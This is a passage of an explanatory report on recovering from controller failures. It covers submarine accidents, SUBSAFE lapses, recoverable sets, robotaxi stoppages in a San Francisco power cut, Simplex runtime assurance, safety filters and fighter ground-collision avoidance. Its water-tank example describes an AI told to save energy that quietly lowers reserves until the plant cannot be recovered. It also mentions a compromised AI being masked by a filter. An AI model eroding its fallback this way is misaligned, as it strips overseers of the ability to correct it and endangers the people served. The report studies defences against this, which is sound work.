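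*Crippled Sub Challenged Crew's Skills* (Hamilton, 2005) reports that within seconds, a helmsman with a broken arm pulled the switch that blows the main ballast tanks. But three of the four forward tanks were leaking badly. The National Interest's *This Picture Proves a U.S. Nuclear Submarine Can Smash Into a 'Mountain'* reports that a full minute passed before the submarine began to rise, though the crew member watching the depth gauge said he didn't know how long he had waited.

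The crew then had to keep the submarine on the surface. A low-pressure blower pumped air into the damaged tanks all the way to Guam, which took about 52 hours. The blower was designed for intermittent use, but Hamilton reports that it ran for more than 30 hours. Engineers ashore worked out how to use the diesel engine instead if the blower failed, according to messages attributed to the commander of the Pacific submarine force and reposted in *What Really Happened?* (2005). In bad weather, the captain brought everyone in from the bridge and shut the hatches because the submarine had so little buoyancy to spare.

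San Francisco's recovery worked despite severe damage, but its crew had advantages that Thresher's lacked. The reactor, propulsion and electrical systems kept running, and the hull around the crew stayed watertight. The accident therefore tested recovery with damaged ballast tanks and full power, but not the worse case of flooding without power. Staying afloat for two days also depended on a machine running well beyond its intended use, which nobody could have counted on.

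The Navy's investigation found that the mountain was missing from the chart in use but that other charts aboard showed a hazard nearby, the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2005) reported. The investigation also found that following procedures would most likely have avoided the accident, whereas early reports had suggested that the crew did everything right and that the mountain was uncharted. SUBSAFE does not cover navigation, so the recovery equipment saved the submarine from a mistake outside the programme.

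#### USS Connecticut, 2021

On 2 October 2021, Connecticut struck an uncharted feature while submerged. Cavanaugh's official report (2021), *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object*, describes the recovery almost minute by minute.

The helmsman steered hard upwards, and the submarine broke the surface about a minute after the impact. The crew then tried to lighten it by pumping water overboard, but the pumping system moved no water, even though they had set it up correctly. Five minutes after the impact, the submarine had lost nearly all its speed and started to sink again. A minute later, it was at 74 feet and still sinking, and the captain ordered an emergency blow of the ballast tanks.

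The crew got the pumps working 12 minutes after the impact and removed about 100,000 pounds of water. One pump's motor controller was known to overheat, and the crew had standing orders to watch it. Forty minutes later the controller glowed red and began to smoke, and the crew had to cut power to the pumps to put the fire out.

Communication also broke down. The officer in charge ordered the submarine to level off at 160 feet and then to stop its engines, but the diving officer missed both orders. Someone reported that an oil system in the engine room had burst, but the oil was about five gallons of cooking oil.

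Cavanaugh judged that the accident could have sunk the submarine and that the crew's response was effective. The crew recovered because they had more than one way to gain buoyancy, and the emergency blow still worked when the pumps did not. But they had gone to sea with a known defect in one of the pumps they would need, and that pump failed under sustained use.

Connecticut's crew had also passed their evaluations before the accident, but Cavanaugh found that they performed to standard only when inspectors were watching. After the San Francisco accident, the Navy had collected its navigation guidance in a single manual, which Connecticut's crew had but did not follow.

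Two successful recoveries are encouraging, but they are too few to estimate closely how often recovery fails. Even if it failed half the time, two attempts would both succeed one time in four. Also, neither crew had to deal with a flooded engine room.

Recovery equipment can also cause accidents. In 2001, USS Greeneville was demonstrating an emergency blow when it struck the Japanese training ship Ehime Maru from below and sank it. Nine people aboard the Ehime Maru died, including four high school students.

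### Lapses that sank nothing

The first serious lapse came when SUBSAFE was about 20 years old. In 1984, NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and in 1985 it set up the independent safety office. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and several SUBSAFE components failed. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior submarine experts to investigate, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency.

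According to Sullivan, the reviews found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements, and they were lax about keeping submarines in their approved configuration. NASA places the senior group's work between 1986 and 1988, and the Navy began revising the SUBSAFE manual in the same period. Sullivan didn't say how long the decline had gone on before anyone noticed.

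No certified submarine sank in those years, so the loss record looked as good while the programme was deteriorating as it did before and after. Losses are so rare that a safety programme can deteriorate for years before a loss reveals it, and a clean record can encourage the deterioration.

In the longest known lapse, Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls from 1985 to 2017. KNKX (2022) reported that the fraud covered about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy. The foundry's owner, Bradken, was the Navy's leading supplier of this kind of steel.

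The deception lasted 32 years and ended in May 2017, after a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. Kent Reporter's *Auburn woman pleads guilty to defrauding U.S. government* says there is no evidence that managers knew before then. Bradken agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million under a deferred prosecution agreement (Johnson, 2020, *Feds*). In 2022 a court sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison.

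False test results are a serious weakness in a system built on objective quality evidence, because an auditor who compares a false result with the standard will pass it, however carefully the shipyard has filed it. The fraud could be caught only if someone retested the metal or noticed that the records had changed. San Francisco's survival is not evidence about the suspect steel, because the submarine entered service in 1981, four years before the falsification began.

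In an earlier welding case at the Newport News shipyard in Virginia, the Navy kept the first three Virginia-class submarines in port while it investigated weak pipe welds. According to Fein in *Navy Report*, the Navy eventually concluded that bad welds were unlikely to fail and that any that did would leak before breaking, giving the crew time to act.

In 2024, the same shipyard found that some welders had knowingly ignored procedures. The faulty welds affected 26 ships (*Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard*, 2024), three of which were already in service, including the submarines Hyman G. Rickover and New Jersey. NAVSEA judged that the welds were not on parts that affected the ships' safety or operation, according to Air Force Times' *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (2024). If so, this was a failure of the yard's quality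 control more than of SUBSAFE, though it also does SUBSAFE work.

According to Chesapeake Bay Magazine's *Faulty Welding Found on Newport News Shipbuilding Submarines, Aircraft Carriers*, the 2024 problem came to light because workers admitted what they had done or called the company's hotline. It is unclear how long the problem had gone on, but nobody stopped it before two submarines entered service. In both this case and the steel fraud, people close to the work exposed the problem. Audits worked better in the 1980s, when the problem was widespread carelessness rather than deliberate concealment by a few people.

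### What it costs, and what NASA took from it

The Navy doesn't appear to publish a total cost for SUBSAFE. Its visible expenses include record-keeping, audits and the time submarines spend in port while engineers resolve doubts. Investigating the suspect steel cost $14 million and took 50,000 hours of engineering work, according to Fox News.

The programme also needs many experts, who are hard to keep. NAVSEA faced cuts and an ageing workforce, and in 1998 it began an effort that brought in more than 1,000 engineers, but its net gain was only 300. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he was still worried about having enough people to support and oversee submarine work properly.

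NASA began its study of SUBSAFE in August 2002. By December, its team had identified several ways in which NASA worked differently from the Navy:

- NASA's programme managers could negotiate their safety requirements, and NASA had often waived requirements that its programmes could not meet.
- NASA's safety staff sometimes advised a project, worked on it directly and checked it as well.
- NASA did not routinely trace selected critical parts through their records before a shuttle launch, as Navy auditors did after major maintenance.
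- NASA had not yet made the Challenger disaster part of a formal training programme, although the Navy used it in its own safety training.

The team suggested that NASA consider setting up a separately funded office to check compliance and adopting safety requirements for future spacecraft that programme managers could not waive by themselves. It doubted that NASA could centralise technical authority as fully as the Navy had.

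About six weeks after the report, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The report didn't predict the accident or show that SUBSAFE's methods would have prevented it, though the timing made the team's concerns look prescient. In May 2003, the Navy's reactor organisation hosted 45 senior NASA managers for a seminar on the decision to launch Challenger. The two agencies also drew up agreements to share data on suppliers and take part in each other's audits and engineering investigations.

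Scott's article goes further and says that SUBSAFE is so effective that NASA uses it. The 2002 report only listed practices for NASA to consider, based on documents, interviews and shipyard visits, and did not measure how many submarines SUBSAFE had saved. The Navy also had things to learn from NASA, and in October 2003 it sent 18 software experts to spend a week with their counterparts there.

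## When a system can still be recovered

An AI can leave a plant in a state from which no fallback can recover it. Similarly, whether a crew can save a flooding submarine depends on its depth and how much power it has left. USS San Francisco still had power and reached the surface, while USS Thresher lost reactor power at a much greater depth and sank.

An operation is *recoverable* if the fallback can bring it from its present state to a safe state before serious harm occurs, using only the powers the fallback has and despite any disturbance on a stated list. For example, if an operator can work only two of a plant's five valves by hand, recovery must be possible with those two. The list of disturbances might include a heatwave or a broken pump, but it can't include everything, because no fallback can handle every disaster. The designers also have to decide in advance what counts as serious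 harm, such as an empty tank or a hospital without water.

A system that can be recovered at noon may be unrecoverable at three, even with the same AI, fallback and staff.

### The recoverable set

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, gives the definition an exact form. Let x be the state of the operation, meaning the numbers that describe it, such as the volume of water in a tank. At each moment the fallback takes an action from U, the set of actions within its power, and the surroundings impose a disturbance from a set D. Let S be the set of safe states, H the set of states that count as serious harm, and T the time available. The *recoverable set* R is then:

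> R = all states x from which the fallback, using only actions in U, can bring the operation into S within time T without entering H on the way, whatever disturbances from D occur

Researchers often study reaching a safe state and staying out of danger separately. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe the *backward reachable set* of a target as all the states from which a system can reach the target within a time limit despite the worst disturbance. Engineers calculate it by starting at the target and working back through time. From a state outside this set, no controller can guarantee reaching the target in time. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which a controller can keep the system out of danger. According to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*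 (2021), all states outside the viability kernel belong to the backward reachable set of the danger zone, so engineers can use the same kind of calculation to find both sets.

Recovery needs a single strategy that both avoids harm along the way and reaches a safe state. A fallback that avoids harm but never reaches a safe state will eventually run out of fuel or staff, and one that reaches a safe state only after the town has run out of water doesn't prevent the harm.

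To find the edge of the set, engineers give every state x a score, V(x), which is the smallest safety margin the operation will ever have, starting from x, if the fallback acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as D allows. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the fallback can avoid failure where V is zero or more, but not where it is negative. An ordinary alarm only compares the present margin with a limit, so it may not go off until long after V has turned negative.

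Calculating V for a real plant is hard. Borquez and colleagues simulated a rocket that had to reach a landing pad within one second. Six numbers describe the rocket's state, which is too many for the traditional method of checking every point on a grid, because 100 values per number would give a trillion points. They instead trained a neural network for about two hours to approximate V, then tested it to bound its error with high confidence. A city's water network takes far more than six numbers to describe. Its designers can use a similar approximation and accept a statistical claim instead of a proof, or they can simplify the model and make sure that every simplification errs on the pessimistic side.

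The fallback also has to rely on instruments, which may be wrong. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to AI agents and notes that an agent's information can fit several real situations. A strict guarantee has to hold for all of them. If a tank's gauge could be wrong by 50 cubic metres, the operator should plan for 50 cubic metres less than it shows.

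### The time budget

The fallback needs time to take over after the AI fails. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) addresses this delay for a machine whose controller has to reboot. The machine must stay safe throughout the reboot and end it in a state that its simple backup controller can handle. An AI-run plant must meet the same two conditions between the start of the failure and the fallback taking over. It is therefore not enough for the plant to be barely inside the recoverable set when the AI fails, because it may drift out before the fallback takes over.

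Physical inertia is what makes recovery possible at all. Even an attacker with complete control of a plant needs some time to push it from a safe state to an unsafe one, as *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) notes. That interval is the time budget, and it can be written as a limit on the steps of the recovery path:

> time to detect + time to decide + time to transfer control + time to take effect < time to harm

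The last term on the left is easy to forget. An operator may start a pump in seconds, but the water may take an hour to reach the people who need it. To guarantee recovery, designers need to use the longest plausible time for every term on the left and the shortest plausible time on the right. If they used averages, many individual recoveries would be too slow.

Suppose an AI controls the pumps that fill a town's water tank. The tank holds 600 cubic metres and the town draws 100 an hour. If the AI fails and the pumps stop, the town has 6 hours of water. Staff need an hour to notice, half an hour to decide, an hour to get someone to the pumping station and an hour and a half to get water flowing into the tank again. Recovery takes 4 hours in total, so it succeeds with 200 cubic metres left in the tank.

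Now suppose the AI is told to save energy. It finds that on a normal day the town never needs more than 300 cubic metres in store, so it stores only that much. If the pumps stop after this change, the tank will be empty in 3 hours, but recovery still takes 4. The plant is no longer recoverable, even though nothing has failed, every customer has water, no alarm has gone off and the electricity bill is lower.

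The plant could no longer be recovered once its stored volume fell to 400 cubic metres, the amount the town uses during a 4-hour recovery. Its recoverable set is every volume above that. The designers could make 400 cubic metres a hard limit that the AI can't override, just as fixed rules limit the AI's commands at Yokkaichi, and add a reserve to allow for gauge errors. The town would lose part of the energy saving but have a working recovery path.

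The line also depends on which disturbances are on the list. If a hot day can raise demand to 150 cubic metres an hour, the town would use all 600 cubic metres in a full tank during a 4-hour recovery. That leaves no margin, so the town would need a bigger tank or a faster recovery.

Detection time is often the hardest term to limit, especially after a silent error. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) compares several designs by how long an attacker could keep the controller corrupted. A controller that restarts only after a crash can stay corrupted until it crashes, while one that restarts on a timer can stay corrupted for at most one interval. An hourly restart would therefore limit the damage without any detector, but only for faults that a restart removes, which do not include errors in the AI's model.

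### Why an off switch is not enough

Several familiar safety properties sound like recoverability, but the town in the example could have any of them and still run out of water:

| Property | Meaning | How the town could still run dry |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failures are rare | The AI fails once in ten years, on a day when the tank holds 300 cubic metres |
| Redundancy | Spare equipment can do the same job | A second copy of the AI takes over and makes the same mistake |
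| Resilience | The service can absorb shocks and return to normal | Water comes back after three days, too late for the hospital |
| Off switch | Someone can stop the AI | Staff stop the AI at once, the pumps stop with it, and the tank is empty 3 hours later |

An operation can be recoverable even if its AI is unreliable. If the AI fails every week but the tank never falls below 400 cubic metres, the town will still have water, although the failures will annoy staff.

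An off switch, which some proposed laws would require, provides only one of the recovery path's five steps, removing the AI's control. Pandya and colleagues similarly criticize the usual safeguards on AI agents for blocking a dangerous action without providing a safe one. For example, if a car is speeding towards an obstacle and the AI controlling it refuses to steer, the car will crash.

Their alternative combines a monitor, which predicts whether an action will lead to harm, with a fallback that substitutes a better action. In simulated driving and online shopping, it did better than blocking on both safety and task completion. This supports designing the fallback together with the monitor. But because both parts were themselves trained AI, good average results in simulation don't prove that any particular recovery will work.

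### Operations that cannot stop

Some operations can stop safely. A distillation column can shut down and sit idle for days, though the plant loses production. An aircraft can't safely shut down in flight. Shutting down a power grid may protect its equipment, but it harms customers, and a patient in intensive care can't go without a ventilator for more than a few minutes.

In these cases designers can't guarantee a stop, but they can guarantee degraded operation at a stated level for a stated time, with something better ready before that time runs out. Aviation already works this way. Regulators approve twin-engined airliners for routes that stay within a stated flying time, often 180 minutes, of an airport the aircraft could reach on one engine. An aircraft that loses an engine has to fly on the other only long enough to land.

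Both the level and the duration matter. In the first version of the tank example, 200 cubic metres remain when the fallback takes over. If the fallback can pump only 80 cubic metres an hour while the town still draws 100, the tank loses 20 an hour and is empty after 10 hours. This safe state lasts long enough if the AI will be back in 8 hours, but not if the supplier has withdrawn it for good. If the town can cut its use to 80 cubic metres an hour, the fallback can continue for as long as it has electricity, spare parts and staff.

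Reducing the service early can also give operators more time. When the tank held only 300 cubic metres, a 4-hour recovery was an hour too long. If operators halve the outflow as soon as they decide to act, an hour and a half after the failure, the remaining 150 cubic metres last another 3 hours, and the recovery finishes with half an hour to spare. Operators can use this option only if someone has already settled whether half the water is enough for the hospital and the fire service, and whose supply they will cut.

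Grid operators do something similar when they disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. In intensive care, a nurse can squeeze air into a patient's lungs by hand if a ventilator fails. This keeps the patient alive, but a hospital that relied on it for 20 patients at once would need 20 nurses doing nothing else.

Some operations may have no recoverable states. Their viability kernel is then empty, and no controller can guarantee safety against the worst disturbances on the list. The designers can give the fallback more power, promise a lower level of service, or take the worst disturbances off the list. Shortening the list takes no effort and doesn't make the operation safer, so a guarantee means little unless the operator publishes the list with it.

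### Automated vehicles and the minimal risk condition

A car can stop almost anywhere, but a stopped car can still cause harm. When an automated car can't continue its trip, it is designed to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. The British standards body, BSI, first defined this in January 2020 as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) had changed the definition to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Both definitions cover only crashes, so a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything satisfies them.

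Another problem is that the most widely used definition, in the SAE J3016 standard on driving automation, lets the minimal risk condition vary with the kind of failure the car has suffered. As a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) points out, this can become circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop the car can manage, every car that stops has achieved it.

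The commentary proposes two terms. The *attainable* condition is the best the automated system can do in its present state. The *expected* condition is what it should achieve given the road and the state of the rest of the vehicle, which normally means stopping outside any lane in use. Suppose a car hits a deer and can still drive, but loses the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear. If the shoulder is free, the automated system has failed by stopping in its lane, even though that may be the best it can do. The expected condition is a proper safe state because its definition doesn't become easier to meet when the system gets worse.

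Even a well-chosen stop is only part of a recovery. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, write that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available at the time and may not be safe. They looked at European, German, Swiss and American rules and found few details about what happens after the stop, and none about removing a defective car from the road. They consider whether a damaged car could "limp" to a better place at reduced performance, a form of degraded operation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car can't minimise risk by stopping unless it first takes account of its surroundings.

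The newest rules leave much of this undecided. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, with examples ranging from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted that the regulation doesn't require a company to report a car that stops successfully in an unsafe place. A company whose cars blocked streets for an entire evening could therefore have no failed stops to report.

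There was plenty of warning that stopped cars could do harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 case in which about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2026, a stopped robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

### The San Francisco power cut

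On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go and waited in place for the answer. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

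California's utilities regulator asked what had happened. The replies, from Waymo (2026) and from the city in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
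| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Most of these stops ended well for the individual car. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all at dark signals, and drove on by themselves after more than 96% of those stops.

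The city's figures look worse. Its transportation agency counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six the previous Saturday, and a quarter of the 42 involved more than one vehicle. A stopped robotaxi held up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city admits it can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut, and most of that day's emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. It also believes its busy staff recorded only some of the incidents.

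Waiting for advice is reasonable for a single car, because the answer usually comes quickly. With hundreds of cars, each one's wait depends on how many others have asked. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 2,400 an hour. At 2,300 requests an hour, they keep up. At 3,000, an increase of less than a third, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a car that asks for advice blocks the road for 15 minutes while it waits.

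A fleet can be unrecoverable even if every car in it would be recoverable on its own, because the cars share the same assistants, tow crews and road. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

The power cut also weakened the means of recovery. It hit Waymo's own facilities, which is why the company had begun calling cars back to its depot at about 3 pm. Waymo also relied partly on whoever needed to get past a stuck car to move it, often a fire crew. Over 24 hours the fire department received 801 calls, 58% more than on an average day. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo later apologised at a public hearing, and both sides agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

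The response was slow relative to the time budget. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend rides, and a patient waiting for an ambulance may have only minutes. Suspending rides in effect switched off the service, but the cars were still on the streets, and reports were most frequent in the next two hours.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should shorten detection. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there ask for help less often. The city wants more, and has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. It worries most about a larger disaster, such as an earthquake. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could then block emergency crews. The phone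 networks that connect the cars to their assistants might also be down.

Two more disruptions followed in 2026, neither caused by a power cut. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several cars caused traffic jams when they could not get through flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused the service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). An alert that counts questions about dark traffic lights would not have detected the flood.

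## Switching automatically from the AI to a simpler controller

During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo took nearly an hour to decide that it should suspend rides. A computer that checks for a condition engineers have defined in advance can decide in a fraction of a second. *Runtime assurance* uses such a computer to take control away from an AI. The design has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, here the AI, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify
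- a simpler controller that engineers have verified, meaning that they have shown by proof or thorough testing that it works under stated conditions
- a monitor that keeps checking whether the simple controller could still recover the operation
- a switch that puts the simple controller in charge just before recovery becomes impossible

Engineers have to trust every part of the system except the AI. They can keep those parts small enough to check line by line, and they don't have to prove anything about the inside of a neural network.

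### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. One of the two controllers must be simple, dependable and able to perform the critical functions. Just having two different controllers isn't enough, because, as Foo explains in lecture slides of the same title about the article, splitting the development effort between several versions of a program can make a system either more or less reliable.

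Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but want to use a faster one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the fast program is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

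A controller's commands are harder to check because often nobody can say what the correct command would have been. Sha's solution is for the monitor to accept a command only if the simple controller could still stabilise the system from the resulting state. The monitor therefore accepts many poor commands, and an AI that wastes energy or wears out a pump keeps control as long as the plant stays recoverable.

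Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control software. Boeing wrote the normal controller for the 777 and based the secondary one on the older 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. This means the normal controller, though better, isn't allowed to use its full abilities where the secondary one couldn't take over.

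The guarantee also depends on the trusted parts working when needed. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt these parts, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault on a stated list. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian nuclear regulation is stricter about the first requirement because it requires a power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems.

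The standards body ASTM International published a standard for this design, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and broadened it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. The standard adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor relies on them. It also allows several recovery functions. For example, a drone that nears the edge of its permitted area might first turn back, then land at once if that fails. Because F3269 is a general pattern, the designers of each aircraft still have to decide which hazards to monitor and when to switch.

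### When to switch

A monitor that switches too late fails to prevent harm, and one that switches too early wastes the AI's abilities. Suppose an AI is driving a vehicle towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the fallback is a simple controller that brakes as hard as it can. The latest safe switching point is:

> switching distance = v × t + v² / (2b)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and b is the deceleration. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the vehicle covers 10 metres during the delay and 40 while braking, so the monitor must switch at 50 metres. At twice the speed it would have to switch at 180 metres, so it needs to recalculate the distance constantly.

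The result is only as good as the numbers in the formula. If the monitor switches at 50 metres but the road is wet or the brakes are slow to respond, the vehicle hits the obstacle:

| Actual braking | Actual delay | Distance needed | Result of switching at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0.5 seconds | 50 metres | Stops just in time |
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 seconds | 60 metres | Hits the obstacle at 32 km/h |
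| 5 m/s² | 1 second | 60 metres | Hits the obstacle at 36 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 1 second | 70 metres | Hits the obstacle at 46 km/h |

The formula also assumes that the AI holds a steady speed during the delay, but the AI can't be trusted to do so. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for that half-second, the vehicle needs almost 57 metres to stop. A careful designer either assumes that the AI will take the worst possible action until the switch takes effect or limits the AI's acceleration.

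One remedy is to assume the weakest plausible braking, such as 4 m/s². The monitor then switches at 60 metres, and on a dry road the vehicle stops with 10 metres to spare. But whenever the AI would have braked between 60 and 50 metres, the monitor interrupts it unnecessarily. Better measurements, such as an estimate of the road's grip, can shrink the margin without making the vehicle less safe.

### Correcting the AI instead of replacing it

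A *safety filter* leaves the AI in control but changes its commands when necessary. Of all the commands that keep the operation recoverable, it picks the one closest to the AI's choice:

> choose u to make |u − u_AI| as small as possible, while keeping the next state in R

Here u_AI is the AI's command, u is the command that reaches the equipment, and R is the recoverable set.

Suppose the same vehicle is 60 metres from the obstacle, the filter acts once a second, and the AI's commands would keep the speed constant. Without intervention, the vehicle would be 40 metres away after one second and still moving at 20 metres per second, which is too close to stop. A simple switch that acted once a second would have to brake at full force now, but the filter only has to slow the vehicle at about 2.1 m/s². After a second, the vehicle is 41 metres away and moving at 17.9 metres per second, exactly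 the distance the formula requires at that speed. If the AI still doesn't brake, the filter increases the braking to about 4.3 m/s² for the next second.

A filter acts less abruptly than a switch, so it suits processes that react badly to sudden changes. It also leaves the AI free to steer or do anything else that doesn't endanger recovery. But the filter has to calculate a safe correction every time it intervenes, while a switch needs only a yes-or-no decision and a working fallback.

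A filter can also hide a failing AI. If the AI's commands get steadily worse and the filter corrects them all, the plant keeps running normally on the edge of its recoverable set, and operators may not notice the problem. Engineers can use the rate of corrections as an alarm. If the filter normally changes one command in a thousand and now changes one in ten, something has gone wrong with the AI, the plant or the filter. Correcting commands isn't enough if the AI may have been compromised, because an attacker would still control everything the filter doesn't check.

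### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence from operational use comes from a system that overrides human pilots. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot has the role that Simplex gives to the AI, a skilled controller that nobody can verify. Fighter pilots can black out in tight turns or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of all pilot deaths in the F-16.

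The computer predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path touches the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The braking example uses the same kind of rule.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the developers' aims in order of priority: doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft, not impeding the mission, and avoiding collisions with the ground. The order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it can't protect them if it annoys them into doing so.

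To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they felt they had to. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the moment pilots felt they had to pull up and the last moment a pull-up would work. Pilots won't consider an intervention within that time premature. Earlier efforts had measured height above the ground, but time worked better. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the main reason the pilots gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms.

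Flight tests ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If an average of one pull-up in 500 failed, the chance of completing that many without a failure would be less than 4%. The tests can't rule out failures in untested conditions, and the design target was to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, as Air Force Magazine reported. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated, so the total may now be higher. These saves are more direct evidence than the Navy's record of submarine losses, because somebody observed each recovery. Neither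 count includes the crashes the system failed to prevent.

*In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) describes one save almost second by second. A student pilot blacked out at 17,000 feet, and 22 seconds later the aircraft was diving at nearly 50 degrees and going supersonic. His instructor radioed him to recover at 12,320 feet and again at 10,800. As the instructor called a third time, the system pulled the aircraft up at 8,760 feet. It was falling more than 1,000 feet a second, so it had less than nine seconds left. The instructor had detected the danger first, but the unconscious pilot could not act on his warnings.

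A pilot from a test squadron told Jaros of three unwanted pull-ups in about 1,000 flight hours. Many early complaints came from pilots practising strafing, in which they dive at a target on the ground and fire. These reports are anecdotal. At the pilot's rate, a monitor in a waterworks that runs continuously would needlessly take control from the AI about 26 times a year. A pilot loses a few seconds each time, while a plant might spend hours in degraded operation.

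The tests also showed that even a brief override can be dangerous. The team at first let pilots override the automatic pull-up at any time, because they insisted on having the final say. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude during an override lasting 0.3 seconds. The team then stopped pilots from rolling the aircraft during a pull-up, but kept a switch that turns the whole system off. An AI that could interrupt its own fallback for a fraction of a second might do similar damage.

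Militaries are still adopting the system. Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, and new flight software has been in testing since July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to start fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

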